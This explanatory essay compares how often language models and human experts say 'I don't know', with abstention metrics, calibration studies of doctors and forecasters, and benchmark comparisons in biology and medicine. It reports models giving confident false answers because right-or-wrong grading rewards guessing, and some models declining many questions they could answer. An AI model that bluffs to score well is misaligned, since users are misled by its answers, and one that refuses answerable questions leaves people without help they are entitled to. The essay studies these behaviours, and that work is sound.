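# Do language models say "I don't know" less often than human experts, and why does it matter for relying on their answers?

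## What counts as saying "I don't know", and how is it measured?

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on language models. Developers build these models in two stages. In pretraining, they train the model on an enormous body of text until it predicts that text well. In post-training, they turn it into an assistant that answers questions. They give it example conversations to imitate, then reward replies that people prefer or that a computer can check. The assistant will answer questions on nearly any subject in fluent prose, but some of what it writes is false. A plausible but false statement from a language model is usually called a hallucination. For example, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, asked three popular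 chatbots what the letters PGGB stand for and got three different expansions, all wrong.

By reputation, a specialist who did not recognise the letters would probably have said so, while a language model would have answered anyway. Whether either reputation is accurate depends a good deal on what we count as an admission of ignorance and what we divide that count by. The general term for such an admission is abstention, which means declining to answer because one does not know, or because nobody could answer the question as it stands. "I don't know" is its plainest form.

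### Three ways to have no answer

Sometimes a question has an answer, but the person or model being asked doesn't know it. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of 6,000 questions hard enough that only an expert in the field would know the answers. One example in its grading instructions is the question of which county contained the 79-acre farm in a 1963 Arkansas Supreme Court case. Someone who doesn't know the answer, Faulkner County, can look it up or ask somebody who does.

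OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out that some real-world questions are unanswerable regardless of a model's size or search ability, so no person or model will ever answer every question correctly.

Sometimes the answer depends on something the questioner left out. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an owner who has a prescription for 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram for their dog and asks how much to give the dog. Nobody can calculate the dose without the dog's weight, so the useful reply is to ask for it.

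Skill at recognising one of these situations does not seem to carry over to the others. Kirichenko and colleagues asked models from 2024 and early 2025 more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Performance ranged from near-perfect on a set of known unknowns to almost zero on a set of medical questions, and the models did much better on questions with no known answer than on questions missing a key detail. So anyone who claims that models never admit ignorance should specify which kind of ignorance they mean. The same applies to claims about experts, whose training covers the limits of their field as well as its contents.

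### Abstaining, hedging and refusing

Some replies neither fully answer a question nor fully decline it. *Know Your Limits*, a survey of research on abstention by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), treats abstention as a spectrum, with a middle region of replies that disclaim knowledge and then offer a guess anyway. Researchers differ on which replies in this region to count as abstentions. Jackson and colleagues instruct their grader to count a reply that disclaims knowing who devised a certain philosophical thought experiment and then suggests two names, one of them correct. Kirichenko and colleagues use a broader definition, which includes replies that express uncertainty or caveats, or that answer only part of the question.

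A lenient definition of "I don't know" can include replies that admit ignorance but then mislead the user. *PhantomBench* (2026), a test built on questions about things that do not exist, included a manual check of 64 replies that graders had classed as abstentions. Of these, 23 went on to make specific claims about related matters, and 11 of the 64 (17%) contained false information.

A hedged reply such as "It was probably Faulkner County" is still an answer. The "probably" is informative only if it matches how often the speaker is right, which is a question about stated confidence. People also give less precise answers when they are unsure. Goldsmith and Koriat (1999) extended their work on withheld answers to cover this choice of how precise to be. For example, someone unsure of the year 1963 can still honestly answer "the early sixties". A test that demands the exact year has no suitable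 category for that reply. Jackson and colleagues created one, "partially correct", for answers that are accurate but too coarse.

Refusing to answer on safety grounds is different from saying "I don't know". A model that declines to explain how to make a nerve agent may know the answer, so its refusal doesn't show whether it can recognise the limits of its knowledge. Wen and colleagues include such refusals in their survey under human values, while Kirichenko and colleagues exclude them.

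Studies with thousands of replies usually use another language model to sort them, and it makes mistakes. The one that Kirichenko and colleagues used to spot abstentions matched human labels on 88% of a sample. Differences of a few percentage points between studies with different graders therefore mean little.

### Two steps to an answer

Koriat and Goldsmith (1996), in *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, describe two steps a person takes after memory supplies a best candidate answer to a question. In the first, monitoring, she judges how likely the candidate is to be right. In the second, control, she compares this likelihood with a minimum she has set, and reports the candidate if the likelihood reaches the minimum and keeps quiet otherwise. The minimum depends on the circumstances. For example, a witness under oath has reason to set it higher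 than a player in a pub quiz.

How high it should be follows from what a mistake costs. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is some number from 0 up to but not including 1. If the candidate has a chance p of being right, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

Answering is better than abstaining when this is greater than zero. Multiplying through by (1 − t) gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t. The −pt terms on both sides cancel, leaving p > t, so one should answer only when the chance of being right exceeds t.

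If t = 0, a wrong answer loses no points, so a candidate who is 70% likely to be right has an expected score of 0.7, and even a wild guess is worth making. Most tests of language models work this way, since they grade answers only as right or not. If t = 0.5, a wrong answer loses 1 point and the expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so answering is still worthwhile. If t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points and the expected score falls to 0.7 − 2.7 = −2, so a candidate with the same knowledge should now say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues describe an equivalent scheme, with the same threshold, in which an error loses no points and an abstention earns t points.

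School examiners have long used such penalties. *No Special K!* (2007), which proposes a rival to Koriat and Goldsmith's framework, tested people on questions from the SAT, the American college entrance exam, and deducted either 0.25 or 4 points per error. Those penalties put the threshold at 0.2 and 0.8, respectively. A blind guess on a question with five options is right one time in five, so under the lower penalty blind guessing gains nothing on average.

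Two answerers can therefore know equally much, judge their own knowledge equally well, and still abstain at different rates because they differ on how bad an error is. A fair comparison has to give both the same stakes, but tests often leave the stakes vague. For example, Jackson and colleagues tell each model that admitting ignorance is better than a wrong answer but not how much better, so each model must set its own threshold for answering.

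### How close people come to the rule

Koriat and Goldsmith gave 71 students the same 60 general-knowledge questions twice. The first time, the students had to answer every question and state how likely each answer was to be right. The second time, they could skip questions. They earned one shekel for each correct answer and lost either one shekel or ten for each error, depending on their group. By the rule above, their thresholds for answering should have been 0.50 and 0.91. Koriat and Goldsmith estimated from the students' choices that the actual thresholds averaged 0.61 and 0.84. The students facing the larger penalty were more cautious, but the difference between the groups was smaller than it should have been. Students were a little too cautious when an error cost one shekel and a little too willing to answer when it cost ten. A simple threshold on stated likelihood still accounted for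 92% of their decisions to answer or skip.

Being allowed to skip questions made the students' answers much more dependable. Students who had to produce their own answers, rather than choose from a list, were right on about 47% of the questions when they had to answer them all. When they could skip questions and an error cost one shekel, 76% of the answers they gave were right. But they got only 38% of all the questions right, because some of the answers they withheld were correct.

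More recent evidence suggests that stakes have a modest effect on how often ordinary people abstain. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people about small visual details in films and always let them decline to answer. In one experiment, paying participants 10 cents for each right answer and deducting 10 cents for each wrong one raised the abstention rate from 32% to 41% among those with no AI to consult. In two others, the rise was about four points and not statistically significant. The form of the test may matter as much as the money. In the one experiment that also asked for confidence ratings, abstention without stakes or AI was only 17%, compared with 36% and 44% in two earlier experiments, and the researchers suspected that asking for ratings had nudged people into guessing.

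This account depends on the monitoring step, and Koriat and Goldsmith showed what happens when that step fails. They gave another 30 students a test that included "deceptive" questions, where a wrong answer comes readily to mind, as Sydney does for the capital of Australia. On average, the students rated their answers to these questions as 32% likely to be right, but only 12% were. They applied almost the same threshold as on ordinary questions, but it could barely separate right answers from wrong ones, because their confidence explained only 3% of the variation in correctness, compared with 64% on the ordinary questions.

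A person who gives a wrong answer instead of saying "I don't know" may have felt no doubt, or may have felt doubt and answered anyway. The Association for Psychological Science's *Teaching Metacognition in Humans Versus Artificial Intelligence* makes the same distinction for language models, between failing to register uncertainty and failing to communicate it. (Metacognition is, roughly, awareness of what one does and does not know.) Counting abstentions does not show which of these failures occurred.

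### Counting abstentions

Graders sort the replies into correct, wrong and abstained, and these counts give several measures. Coverage is the share of all questions that the answerer answers, rightly or wrongly. The overall abstention rate is the share on which it abstains, or one minus coverage. Accuracy is the share of all questions it gets right, so an abstention lowers accuracy as much as an error does. Precision is the share of its answers that are right. The abstention rate when not correct is the number of abstentions divided by the total number of abstentions and wrong answers.

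In this invented example, two answerers face the same 100 questions. C, W and A are the numbers of questions each one answers correctly, answers wrongly and abstains from answering.

| | Formula | Knowledgeable answerer | Ignorant answerer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | C | 80 | 20 |
| Wrong | W | 5 | 48 |
| Abstained | A | 15 | 32 |
| Coverage | (C + W)/100 | 85% | 68% |
| Accuracy | C/100 | 80% | 20% |
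| Precision | C/(C + W) | 94% | 29% |
| Overall abstention rate | A/100 | 15% | 32% |
| Abstention rate when not correct | A/(W + A) | 75% | 40% |

By the overall rate, the ignorant answerer looks like the humble one, with more than twice as many abstentions. But it had 80 occasions to admit ignorance and took 32 of them, whereas the knowledgeable answerer had only 20 and took 15. The relation between the two rates is exact:

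overall abstention rate = (1 − accuracy) × abstention rate when not correct.

The overall rate depends on both how much an answerer doesn't know and how readily it says so. It would fall for a model that learned more facts, even if the model were just as ready to admit what it still didn't know. The rate when not correct removes the first factor, so it is the fairer test for comparing experts with models, or strong models with weak ones. If every question in a set is unanswerable, accuracy is zero and the two rates are equal.

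The hallucination rate that Jackson and colleagues report is the share of questions a model did not get right on which it gave a wrong answer. This is roughly one minus the abstention rate when not correct, but not exactly, because they also keep partially correct answers in the denominator. Terms differ between papers. Koriat and Goldsmith use "accuracy" for precision and "quantity" for accuracy. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of models' knowledge of people, places and other entities, gives hallucination rates as shares of all replies. Two small older models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, each gave a matching description of 38.8% of the entities, yet their hallucination rates were 30.0% and 58.7%. The remaining replies were abstentions, so the abstention rates when not correct were about 51% for Llama and 4% for Gemma.

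The fairer rate should still be reported with accuracy or coverage, since an answerer that declined every question would score 100%. Some models are too cautious in practice, such as GPT-5 Mini, which declined about half of the questions in *KGHaluBench*. Jackson and colleagues combine both concerns in a single index, the number of correct answers minus the number of wrong ones, as a percentage of all questions. This is equivalent to scoring with t = 0.5. A model that refused every question would score zero, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they tested.

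The formula also doesn't distinguish an abstention that prevented an error from one that withheld a correct answer. To tell them apart, a researcher has to ask for a best guess as well, as Koriat and Goldsmith did. Luck distorts the figure too, because a guess that happens to be right drops out of the count. The formula is also biased against people who know a great deal. Their remaining mistakes may well be like the Sydney one, where nothing prompts them to doubt, whereas beginners can often see the gaps in their knowledge. Comparing two answerers on the questions that neither gets right would remove some of that bias.

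## How readily do human experts admit that they do not know?

People who complain that language models never say "I don't know" usually imagine a specialist who would. But researchers have measured experts' confidence more often than their willingness to abstain. In the usual experiment, experts give an answer and rate how sure they are. This tests the monitoring step that Koriat and Goldsmith described, but not the decision to withhold an answer. Even on monitoring alone, professions differ a great deal.

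### Doctors and difficult cases

CRICO's *Bold and Wrong*, a podcast page from a medical malpractice insurer, describes an experiment that Meyer and colleagues published in 2013. They gave 118 American internists four written cases to diagnose, two easier and two harder. The doctors received each case in four stages: the patient's history, the physical examination, general test results and then the definitive tests. After each stage, they listed up to three diagnoses and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. They diagnosed 55.3% of the easier cases correctly and 5.8% of the harder ones, but their average confidence was only slightly lower on the harder cases, at 6.4 compared with 7.2.

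A rating of 6.4 on such a scale need not mean a 64% chance of being right. But these doctors were right on only about one hard case in seventeen, and they were barely less confident than on the easier cases. The hard cases were extreme, though. They misled nearly all the doctors, in the same way that the question about the capital of Australia misleads people. Ordinary clinics presumably see fewer such cases, so the experiment is better evidence of how doctors' confidence fails than of how often it fails.

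A broader review by Aiyer, Higham and Yeung, *Confidence and Certainty in Medical Diagnoses within Acute Healthcare*, covered 77 studies in which clinicians or medical students rated their confidence in a diagnosis. Only 33 analysed how well confidence matched accuracy. Some found overconfidence, particularly on complex cases, while others found underconfidence, particularly among trainees. Experience did not reliably improve the match, but experienced clinicians seemed better at recognising complex cases and lowering their confidence accordingly. Extra information about a patient could make clinicians more confident even when it had no diagnostic value.

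Most of these studies used written cases, which may not reflect behaviour on the ward. In one of them, nurses were less accurate and less confident in a realistic simulation than on paper. The ratings also show only what clinicians told researchers. A doctor can circle 6 out of 10 on a form and still sound certain at the bedside, so the ratings don't measure how often patients hear "I don't know".

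### Being an expert and feeling like one

Han and Dunning (2024) compared experts with non-experts in climate science, psychological statistics and investment in *Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts*. The experts were less overconfident overall and more confident in their correct answers, but when they were wrong, they were at least as confident as the non-experts. According to the John Templeton Foundation's *The overconfidence game*, the experts were less overconfident overall because they got more answers right and were rightly confident about those, rather than because they doubted their mistakes.

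Han and Dunning also measured resolution, which is how much the share of correct answers varies with stated confidence. Someone who is right equally often when sure and when unsure has a resolution of zero. The experts' resolution was low, much like the non-experts'. If both groups abstained below the same level of confidence, the experts' abstention rate when not correct would probably be no higher than the non-experts', and perhaps lower. But that rate is biased against people who know a lot.

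Asking about things that do not exist avoids this problem, because nobody can know anything about them. *PhantomBench* tests models with such questions, and psychologists have used them on people for longer. They call it overclaiming when someone claims to know an invented term. In *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds* (2015), Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning found that people who rated their own financial knowledge highly were more likely to claim knowledge of non-existent financial concepts, regardless of how much they actually knew. The effect was specific to the subject, so people who thought they knew biology overclaimed in biology. In a further experiment, described in the paper's abstract as reproduced in Bownds's *Overclaiming* (2015), participants took either an easy or a difficult geography quiz. The easy quiz made people feel more expert and led them to claim familiarity with places that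 did not exist.

That research shows the danger of feeling like an expert, which is different from being one. *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?* (Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning, 2024) pooled 17 studies to separate the two. The more people knew about a topic, the less they overclaimed, and knowledge protected them most when they also saw themselves as experts. Comparisons of experts with novices in medicine and developmental psychology gave the same result. The protection was modest. It seems to come partly from knowledgeable people judging faster and more automatically whether they have met a term, while others deliberate and may wrongly convince themselves that it is familiar.

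So experts may be fairly good at noticing that a term does not belong to their field, but much worse at noticing that they hold a false belief about a real term. That would reconcile the overclaiming results with Han and Dunning's.

### Forecasting rain and forecasting politics

Weather forecasters have a much better record than doctors. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain also states how uncertain she is, which is more precise than saying "I don't know". Winkler and Murphy (1975), in *Point and Area Precipitation Probability Forecasts*, studied 771 sets of forecasts made over one winter by 14 forecasters at the St. Louis office of the US National Weather Service. The forecasters' average probability of precipitation at a given point in the area was within 0.002 of the observed frequency, 0.227. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation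 and Temperature*, reported that forecasters could also give reliable probabilities for temperatures.

Matching the average is a weak test, since a forecaster who said 23% every day would pass it. Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, applied stricter tests to almost 13 million forecasts from three American providers. In the cooler half of the year, the National Weather Service's next-day forecasts had 47% less squared error than always forecasting the average frequency of rain. Its calibration was good but imperfect. In the warmer half, only its next-day forecasts of 10% and 90% matched how often it rained to within the range chance would explain, though with almost 250,000 forecasts even small deviations fall outside that range.

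Political experts have done worse. Over almost 20 years, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected 82,361 predictions from 284 experts. According to a review of Tetlock's *Superforecasting*, about 15% of the events they gave little or no chance happened, and about 27% of their "sure things" did not. Collins explains in *Expert Political judgment* that the experts typically divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position. Dividing the points equally was the closest an expert could come to answering "I don't know." The experts' forecasts were barely more accurate than an equal split. Expertise in the subject raised their confidence more than their accuracy.

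Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, confirm that experts struggled to outperform people from other fields, but reject the common claim that Tetlock's results show experts do no better than a chimpanzee throwing darts. They also examined a small set of forecasts reaching up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not at predicting changes to national borders. An expert's confidence can therefore be more reliable on one topic than on another within the same discipline.

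Political experts were also slow to admit ignorance after their predictions failed. Bet On It's *Two Flawless Articles on Overconfidence* summarises a 1999 paper by Tetlock in which experts who were at least 80% certain of a prediction were right only 45% of the time. One of the questions, put to specialists in 1988, was whether the Soviet Union would still exist in 1993. A single upheaval like that can make many forecasts wrong at once, so the figure may exaggerate the experts' usual overconfidence. Those who had been wrong often said that they had almost been right, or that prediction was nearly impossible. If they believed it was nearly impossible, they should have said so when they were first asked, instead of claiming to be 80% certain.

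### Feedback, practice and penalties

Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) note in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* that Tetlock's experts lacked rewards for accuracy, training in the use of probabilities, practice and, perhaps most important, prompt and unambiguous feedback. Weather forecasters have plenty of practice and feedback. They can check tonight's rain forecast against the rain gauge by morning, and they forecast rain again on the next shift.

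The St. Louis experiment illustrates how much practice matters. Winkler and Murphy also asked the forecasters for the chance of precipitation somewhere in the area, which their job did not normally require. The forecasters' average was 0.240, while the true frequency was 0.332. In 59 of the 771 sets, they gave the whole area a lower chance than a single point inside it, which is logically impossible. Their good calibration on a familiar question did not carry over to a closely related one, even though they were forecasting the same weather on the same shifts and had written definitions in front of them.

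Doctors often get no such correction. A patient who does not return may have recovered or gone to another doctor, and Aiyer and colleagues point out that clinicians who hear nothing may carry on as if they had been right. In the studies Aiyer and colleagues reviewed, feedback during training improved calibration, as did explicit instructions to consider alternative diagnoses. Asking clinicians to reflect on their decisions did not seem to help.

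Moore and colleagues tried to create good conditions for political forecasting in a tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. Their 2,860 forecasters, whom they recruited from professional societies, science blogs and elsewhere, made 494,552 forecasts over three years. IARPA graded each research team with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If an event has a chance p of happening and a forecaster states f, the expected score is

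p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term does not depend on the forecast, so the score is lowest when f = p. On a yes-or-no question with even odds, a forecaster who says 50% scores 0.25, while one who claims to be certain scores 0.5 on average. Forecasters therefore get the best average Brier score by stating their uncertainty honestly.

The forecasters' confidence exceeded their accuracy by only about 3%, and by 1% among those who had training and worked in teams. An hour of training halved overconfidence over the following year. The researchers varied only training and teamwork, so we can't tell from the tournament how much the other conditions contributed. The tournament's participants and questions also differed from Tetlock's, so the contrast with his experts is suggestive at best.

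There is less evidence on whether penalties alone would restrain experts. Bet On It describes an experiment by Hoelzl and Rustichini in which people chose between betting on their own performance in a vocabulary test and taking an even chance of winning. When the task was unfamiliar, their choices shifted from overconfidence to underconfidence, and the shift was significant only when real money was at stake. But the participants were ordinary people, and so were the students who became more cautious when Koriat and Goldsmith set larger penalties.

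### Reasons to hide doubt

Experts who feel unsure may have reasons not to say so. Bickel and colleagues found that The Weather Channel, a commercial broadcaster, deliberately avoided forecasting a 50% chance of rain because it believed users would take the figure as a sign that it lacked knowledge. This policy made its forecasts less accurate. Rain fell in only about 22% of the periods studied, so a 50% chance was more than twice the usual risk and useful to know about.

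Doctors face similar expectations. CRICO notes that a confident doctor reassures worried patients. Aiyer et al. suggest that clinicians may also adjust how certain they sound to colleagues, because people listen to those who seem confident. A 2025 column in The Irish Times argues that the more expert people become, the more they fear that admitting ignorance will damage their credibility. It also describes media training courses that teach people to avoid saying "I don't know" by acknowledging the question, moving to a safer topic and delivering a prepared message.

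Fear of a lawsuit probably gives a doctor a reason to order another test or call in a specialist, but also a reason to avoid recording her doubts.

Scientific American's *You Don't Know as Much as You Think* observes that people claim to know more than they do partly to look clever when others are judging them, and partly because they honestly overestimate their knowledge. A workplace that made it safe to admit ignorance would help people who are hiding their doubts, but it would do little for people who have no doubts, because they need to find out when they are wrong.

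### Passing the question on

Experts can also act on doubt without stating it. A family doctor who suspects a rare blood disease can order a test, look up the condition or refer the patient to a haematologist, in effect declining to give a diagnosis without saying "I don't know".

A review by Aiyer and colleagues found several signs that clinicians act on their uncertainty. Less confident hospital doctors ordered more tests, and better-calibrated pathologists were more likely to request further tests when unsure. Less confident clinicians also gave less specific diagnoses. The review found only one study of group decisions. In that study, a panel from several disciplines was better calibrated than a single clinician, which gives some support for asking a colleague.

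These habits help only when experts notice their own doubt. In the experiment by Meyer and colleagues, doctors with higher confidence requested fewer additional tests. Doctors did ask for more reference materials on the harder cases, but CRICO reports that they generally did not seek more tests or consultations. A referral is also not always a sign of doubt. One study in Aiyer and colleagues' review linked higher confidence to more referrals, perhaps because a doctor can be sure that someone else should handle the problem.

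Specialisation also spares experts many questions they could not answer. A cardiologist mostly sees patients whom another doctor has referred for likely heart trouble, and can send the rest elsewhere. Some experts still speak outside their specialty. KevinMD's *Why epistemic trespassing in medicine is a dangerous trend* (2026), an opinion piece, criticises physicians who speak with authority on subjects far outside their training, such as a neurosurgeon who pronounces on nutrition.

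Written tests leave out most of this behaviour. In most of the studies that Aiyer and colleagues reviewed, doctors had to give a single diagnosis, which was marked right or wrong. Even a doctor who would normally have phoned a colleague had to write something down. Such tests make careful experts look more willing to guess than they are at work, while experts who feel no doubt probably behave much the same in both settings.

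## What happens when experts and models take the same test and may decline to answer?

Few researchers have given experts and language models the same questions and let both decline to answer. In the existing studies, which were in biology and medicine, some models abstained more often than the experts and others much less often. The order can also reverse when one measures abstentions as a share of the questions not answered correctly instead of all questions.

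### Laboratory biology

LAB-Bench tests skills that biologists use in research. *EMBL AI Librarian* (2026), a paper from the European Molecular Biology Laboratory about a literature-search tool, reports results on four of the test's eight parts: looking up facts in databases, planning DNA cloning, manipulating biological sequences, and finding errors in laboratory protocols. It compares human experts with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, both from 2024, and with the newer GPT-5.4.

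The figures below are averages over the four parts, for models working without the search tool. The paper reports coverage and accuracy. The share of wrong answers is coverage minus accuracy, and the share of abstentions is 100% minus coverage.

| Percentage of questions | Experts | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 73.2 | 50.5 | 35.2 | 35.1 |
| Wrong | 14.8 | 35.4 | 35.0 | 21.6 |
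| Abstained | 12.0 | 14.1 | 29.8 | 43.3 |
| **Abstention rate when not correct** | 45% | 28% | 46% | 67% |

Contrary to their reputation, all three models abstained more often than the experts, but they also lacked the right answer more often. Out of every 100 questions, the experts failed to answer about 27 correctly, including 12 on which they abstained. GPT-5.4 failed to answer about 50 correctly, including 14 on which it abstained. So when GPT-5.4 lacked the right answer, it was considerably more likely than an expert to give a wrong one. GPT-4o abstained on about the same share of the questions it couldn't answer correctly as the experts did, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on a larger share.

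The newest of the three models abstained least often. Compared with GPT-4o, it answered 15 more questions in every 100 correctly and abstained on 16 fewer. Its answers were more likely to be right, with a precision of 58% compared with 49%, but a user would have received about as many wrong answers from either model.

Whether that is an improvement depends on how heavily errors are penalized. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one, the experts score 58 out of 100, GPT-5.4 scores 15, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 14 and GPT-4o roughly zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet nearly matches GPT-5.4 despite giving far fewer correct answers, because it declined more often. If a wrong answer loses two points, the experts still score 44, but GPT-5.4 falls to −20 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to −8, which is worse than the zero each would get by declining every question.

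The averages hide large differences between the four parts. The next table gives the abstention rate when not correct for each.

| | Experts | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Databases | 53% | 41% | 67% | 86% |
| Cloning | 45% | 16% | 58% | 67% |
| Sequences | 36% | 32% | 32% | 49% |
| Protocols | 43% | 21% | 10% | 52% |

GPT-5.4 declined to answer less often than the experts on every part of the test, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined more often on every part. GPT-4o's average rate was about the same as the experts', but its rates varied much more from part to part. It usually declined when it lacked a database entry, but when it could not find the fault in a protocol, it nearly always named one anyway. A missing database entry is perhaps easier to notice than a flaw in one's own reasoning about an experiment.

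Some of these rates depend on very few questions. GPT-5.4's percentages on the cloning part match a set of 33 questions, with 14 right, 16 wrong and 3 declined. If it had declined two of the questions it got wrong, its rate would have risen from 16% to 26%. The difference on sequences, 36% against 32%, is also too small to mean much. The gap on protocols is wider and in the same direction as the others.

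### Finding facts in scientific papers

Results on LitQA2, another part of LAB-Bench, favoured the model over the experts. LitQA2 has 248 multiple-choice questions about findings that appear in the body of a recent paper but not in its abstract. Each question includes "insufficient information" as an option, and some questions are meant to be unanswerable.

Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues (2024), in *Language Agents Achieve Superhuman Synthesis of Scientific Knowledge*, used LitQA2 to compare PaperQA2 with nine people who had or were studying for a PhD in biology or a related science. PaperQA2 uses language models to search for papers, select and summarise the relevant passages, and answer from them. The participants had up to a week for each quiz of 20 to 40 questions and could search the internet and use their institutions' journal subscriptions. The researchers asked them not to use AI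 tools but could not enforce this.

PaperQA2 and the people had almost the same accuracy, 66.0% and 67.7%. PaperQA2 chose "insufficient information" on 21.9% of the questions, and its precision, the share of its answers that were correct, was 85.2%, compared with 73.8% for the people. Accuracy equals precision times coverage, the share of questions answered, so the people answered about 92% of the questions (67.7/73.8) and abstained on about 8%. This is an approximation, because their accuracy and precision are averages over nine people who differed a good deal.

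On this test, the experts were more likely than PaperQA2 to answer when they didn't have the right answer. They declined in about 26% of those cases, while PaperQA2 declined in about 64%. Out of every 100 questions, the experts gave about 24 wrong answers and PaperQA2 gave about 12.

The experts had a financial reason to guess. The researchers paid them a base rate of $3 to $6 for each question they completed, plus a bonus for each correct answer, and didn't penalize wrong answers. The bonus per correct answer depended on their overall score. It was $1 for scores below 60%, half the base rate for scores between 60% and 80%, and the full base rate for scores of 80% or above. On a 40-question quiz, someone with a $6 base rate would earn a bonus of $93 (31 × $3) for 31 correct answers and $192 (32 × $6) for 32, so one lucky guess could be worth $99.

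PaperQA2's language model, by contrast, had instructions in its prompt to reply that it could not answer if the passages it had found were insufficient. The result therefore shows that developers can build a system that abstains more readily than experts who are paid to guess. It is weak evidence of how either would behave under the same instructions, and it may well understate how cautious biologists are when a mistake would embarrass them or ruin an experiment.

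The developers used LitQA2 while designing PaperQA2, so they could have tuned the system to the test. To check, they wrote 101 new questions after finishing most of the engineering. PaperQA2's accuracy on these did not differ significantly from its accuracy on the earlier 147.

The researchers also built a system on top of PaperQA2 to find contradictions between papers. They gave it 42 claims from their own fields that, as far as they knew, no one had reported on, and it correctly chose "lack of evidence" for 98% of them. It did less well on claims from real papers, so judging how much the evidence shows seems to be harder than noticing that there is none. Five experts who read the same passages agreed with one another on about 76% of these claims but with the system on only 60%, and the researchers suspected that the system's overconfidence was the main reason.

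*EMBL AI Librarian* includes a harder version of LitQA2 with the answer options removed. The EMBL researchers kept 91 questions and asked GPT-5.4 to write an answer or abstain. Without a search tool, GPT-5.4 answered all 91, getting 16 right (17.6%) and 75 wrong. Its abstention rate when not correct was zero, compared with 28% on the four laboratory tasks. With a search tool, it declined a few. The questions are about obscure findings that a model is unlikely to remember, so it had good reason to decline. Perhaps GPT-5.4 never abstained without the search tool because it had no printed option, such as "insufficient information", to prompt it. But the questions also differ from the laboratory tasks, and no experts took the version without options.

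### Declining the right questions

An answerer gains little from abstaining if it declines the wrong questions. A large medical test makes it possible to check this for two older models. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Numerical Versus Semantic Medical Knowledge*, Avnat, Levy and colleagues (2025) generated multiple-choice questions from a database of findings in more than 50,000 medical publications. Kahun Medical, a company that employs some of the researchers, compiled the database. Most questions are numeric and ask for the range in which a statistic falls, such as the share of patients with a disease who have a certain symptom. Others, which the researchers call semantic, ask which of several findings are most common. Every question includes the option "I do not know".

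The researchers put 22,000 numeric questions to GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, two leading models of early 2024. Some answer rates are mixed up in a table in the paper, but the counts in the text agree with one another.

| Numeric questions | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 12,038 | 8,583 |
| Wrong | 9,177 | 5,422 |
| Abstained | 785 | 7,995 |
| Coverage | 96% | 64% |
| Precision | 57% | 61% |
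| **Abstention rate when not correct** | 8% | 60% |

Both models came out within a few months of each other and answered the same questions, but one abstained more than seven times as often as the other. Any general statement about how often language models abstain would have been wrong about at least one of them.

Claude 3 Opus declined to answer more than a third of the questions, but its precision was only four or five percentage points higher than GPT-4's. If a correct answer earned one point and a wrong answer lost one, Claude 3 Opus would have scored 14% of the maximum and GPT-4 13%.

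GPT-4's results suggest why. GPT-4 was right on 59.5% of the 13,867 questions that both models answered, compared with 51.5% of the 7,348 that it answered and Claude 3 Opus declined. So the questions that Claude 3 Opus declined were only a little harder for GPT-4. This is an imperfect guide to how hard they were for Claude 3 Opus, which may have declined some questions that were hard for it but not for GPT-4. Avnat and colleagues found a similar weakness across groups of disorders. Neither model's accuracy on a group correlated significantly with how readily it answered questions about that group.

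How often Claude 3 Opus answered also depended on the type of question. It answered more than 90% of the semantic questions, although its precision on them, 69%, was not much higher than on the numeric ones. It seems to have declined questions because they asked for numbers, rather than because its answers were much less likely to be right. A physician who asked it only which symptoms are common would rarely have seen it decline.

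Two physicians and four medical students in their clinical years answered 100 of the numeric questions without pay. They could answer "I do not know" at first, but then had to guess on those questions. 82.3% of the answers they chose to give were right, compared with 78.2% of all their answers once the guesses were included. When the researchers removed the "I do not know" option for the models, accuracy fell from 64.3% to 59.3% for Claude 3 Opus and from 55.8% to 53.3% for GPT-4, but neither drop was statistically significant.

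The two human figures allow an estimate of how often these people abstained. Let A be the share of questions they declined and g the share of their forced guesses that were right. Then

0.823 × (1 − A) + g × A = 0.782, so A = 0.041/(0.823 − g).

If the experts guessed at random among three ranges, g is about 0.33 and A is about 8%. If they guessed as well as someone who always chose the most common answer, which was right 47% of the time, g is 0.47 and A is about 12%. Under these assumptions, their abstention rate when not correct was roughly 34% to 43%, well above GPT-4's and well below Claude 3 Opus's, though the models' rates come from a much larger set of questions.

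The estimate is rough, but it is consistent with the other two tests. When experts lacked the right answer, they abstained about 45% of the time on the laboratory tasks, about 26% on LitQA2 and perhaps 40% here. On all three tests, they gave a wrong answer more often than they abstained. These results don't show that experts reliably recognise the limits of their knowledge, although people assume they do when they criticise language models. Experts gave fewer wrong answers than most of the models mainly because they knew more.

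### Reading scans when errors cost points

None of these tests deducted points from the experts for wrong answers. A radiology test did, and the experts did better than the models. The history of that test also shows how much a test's rules can hide.

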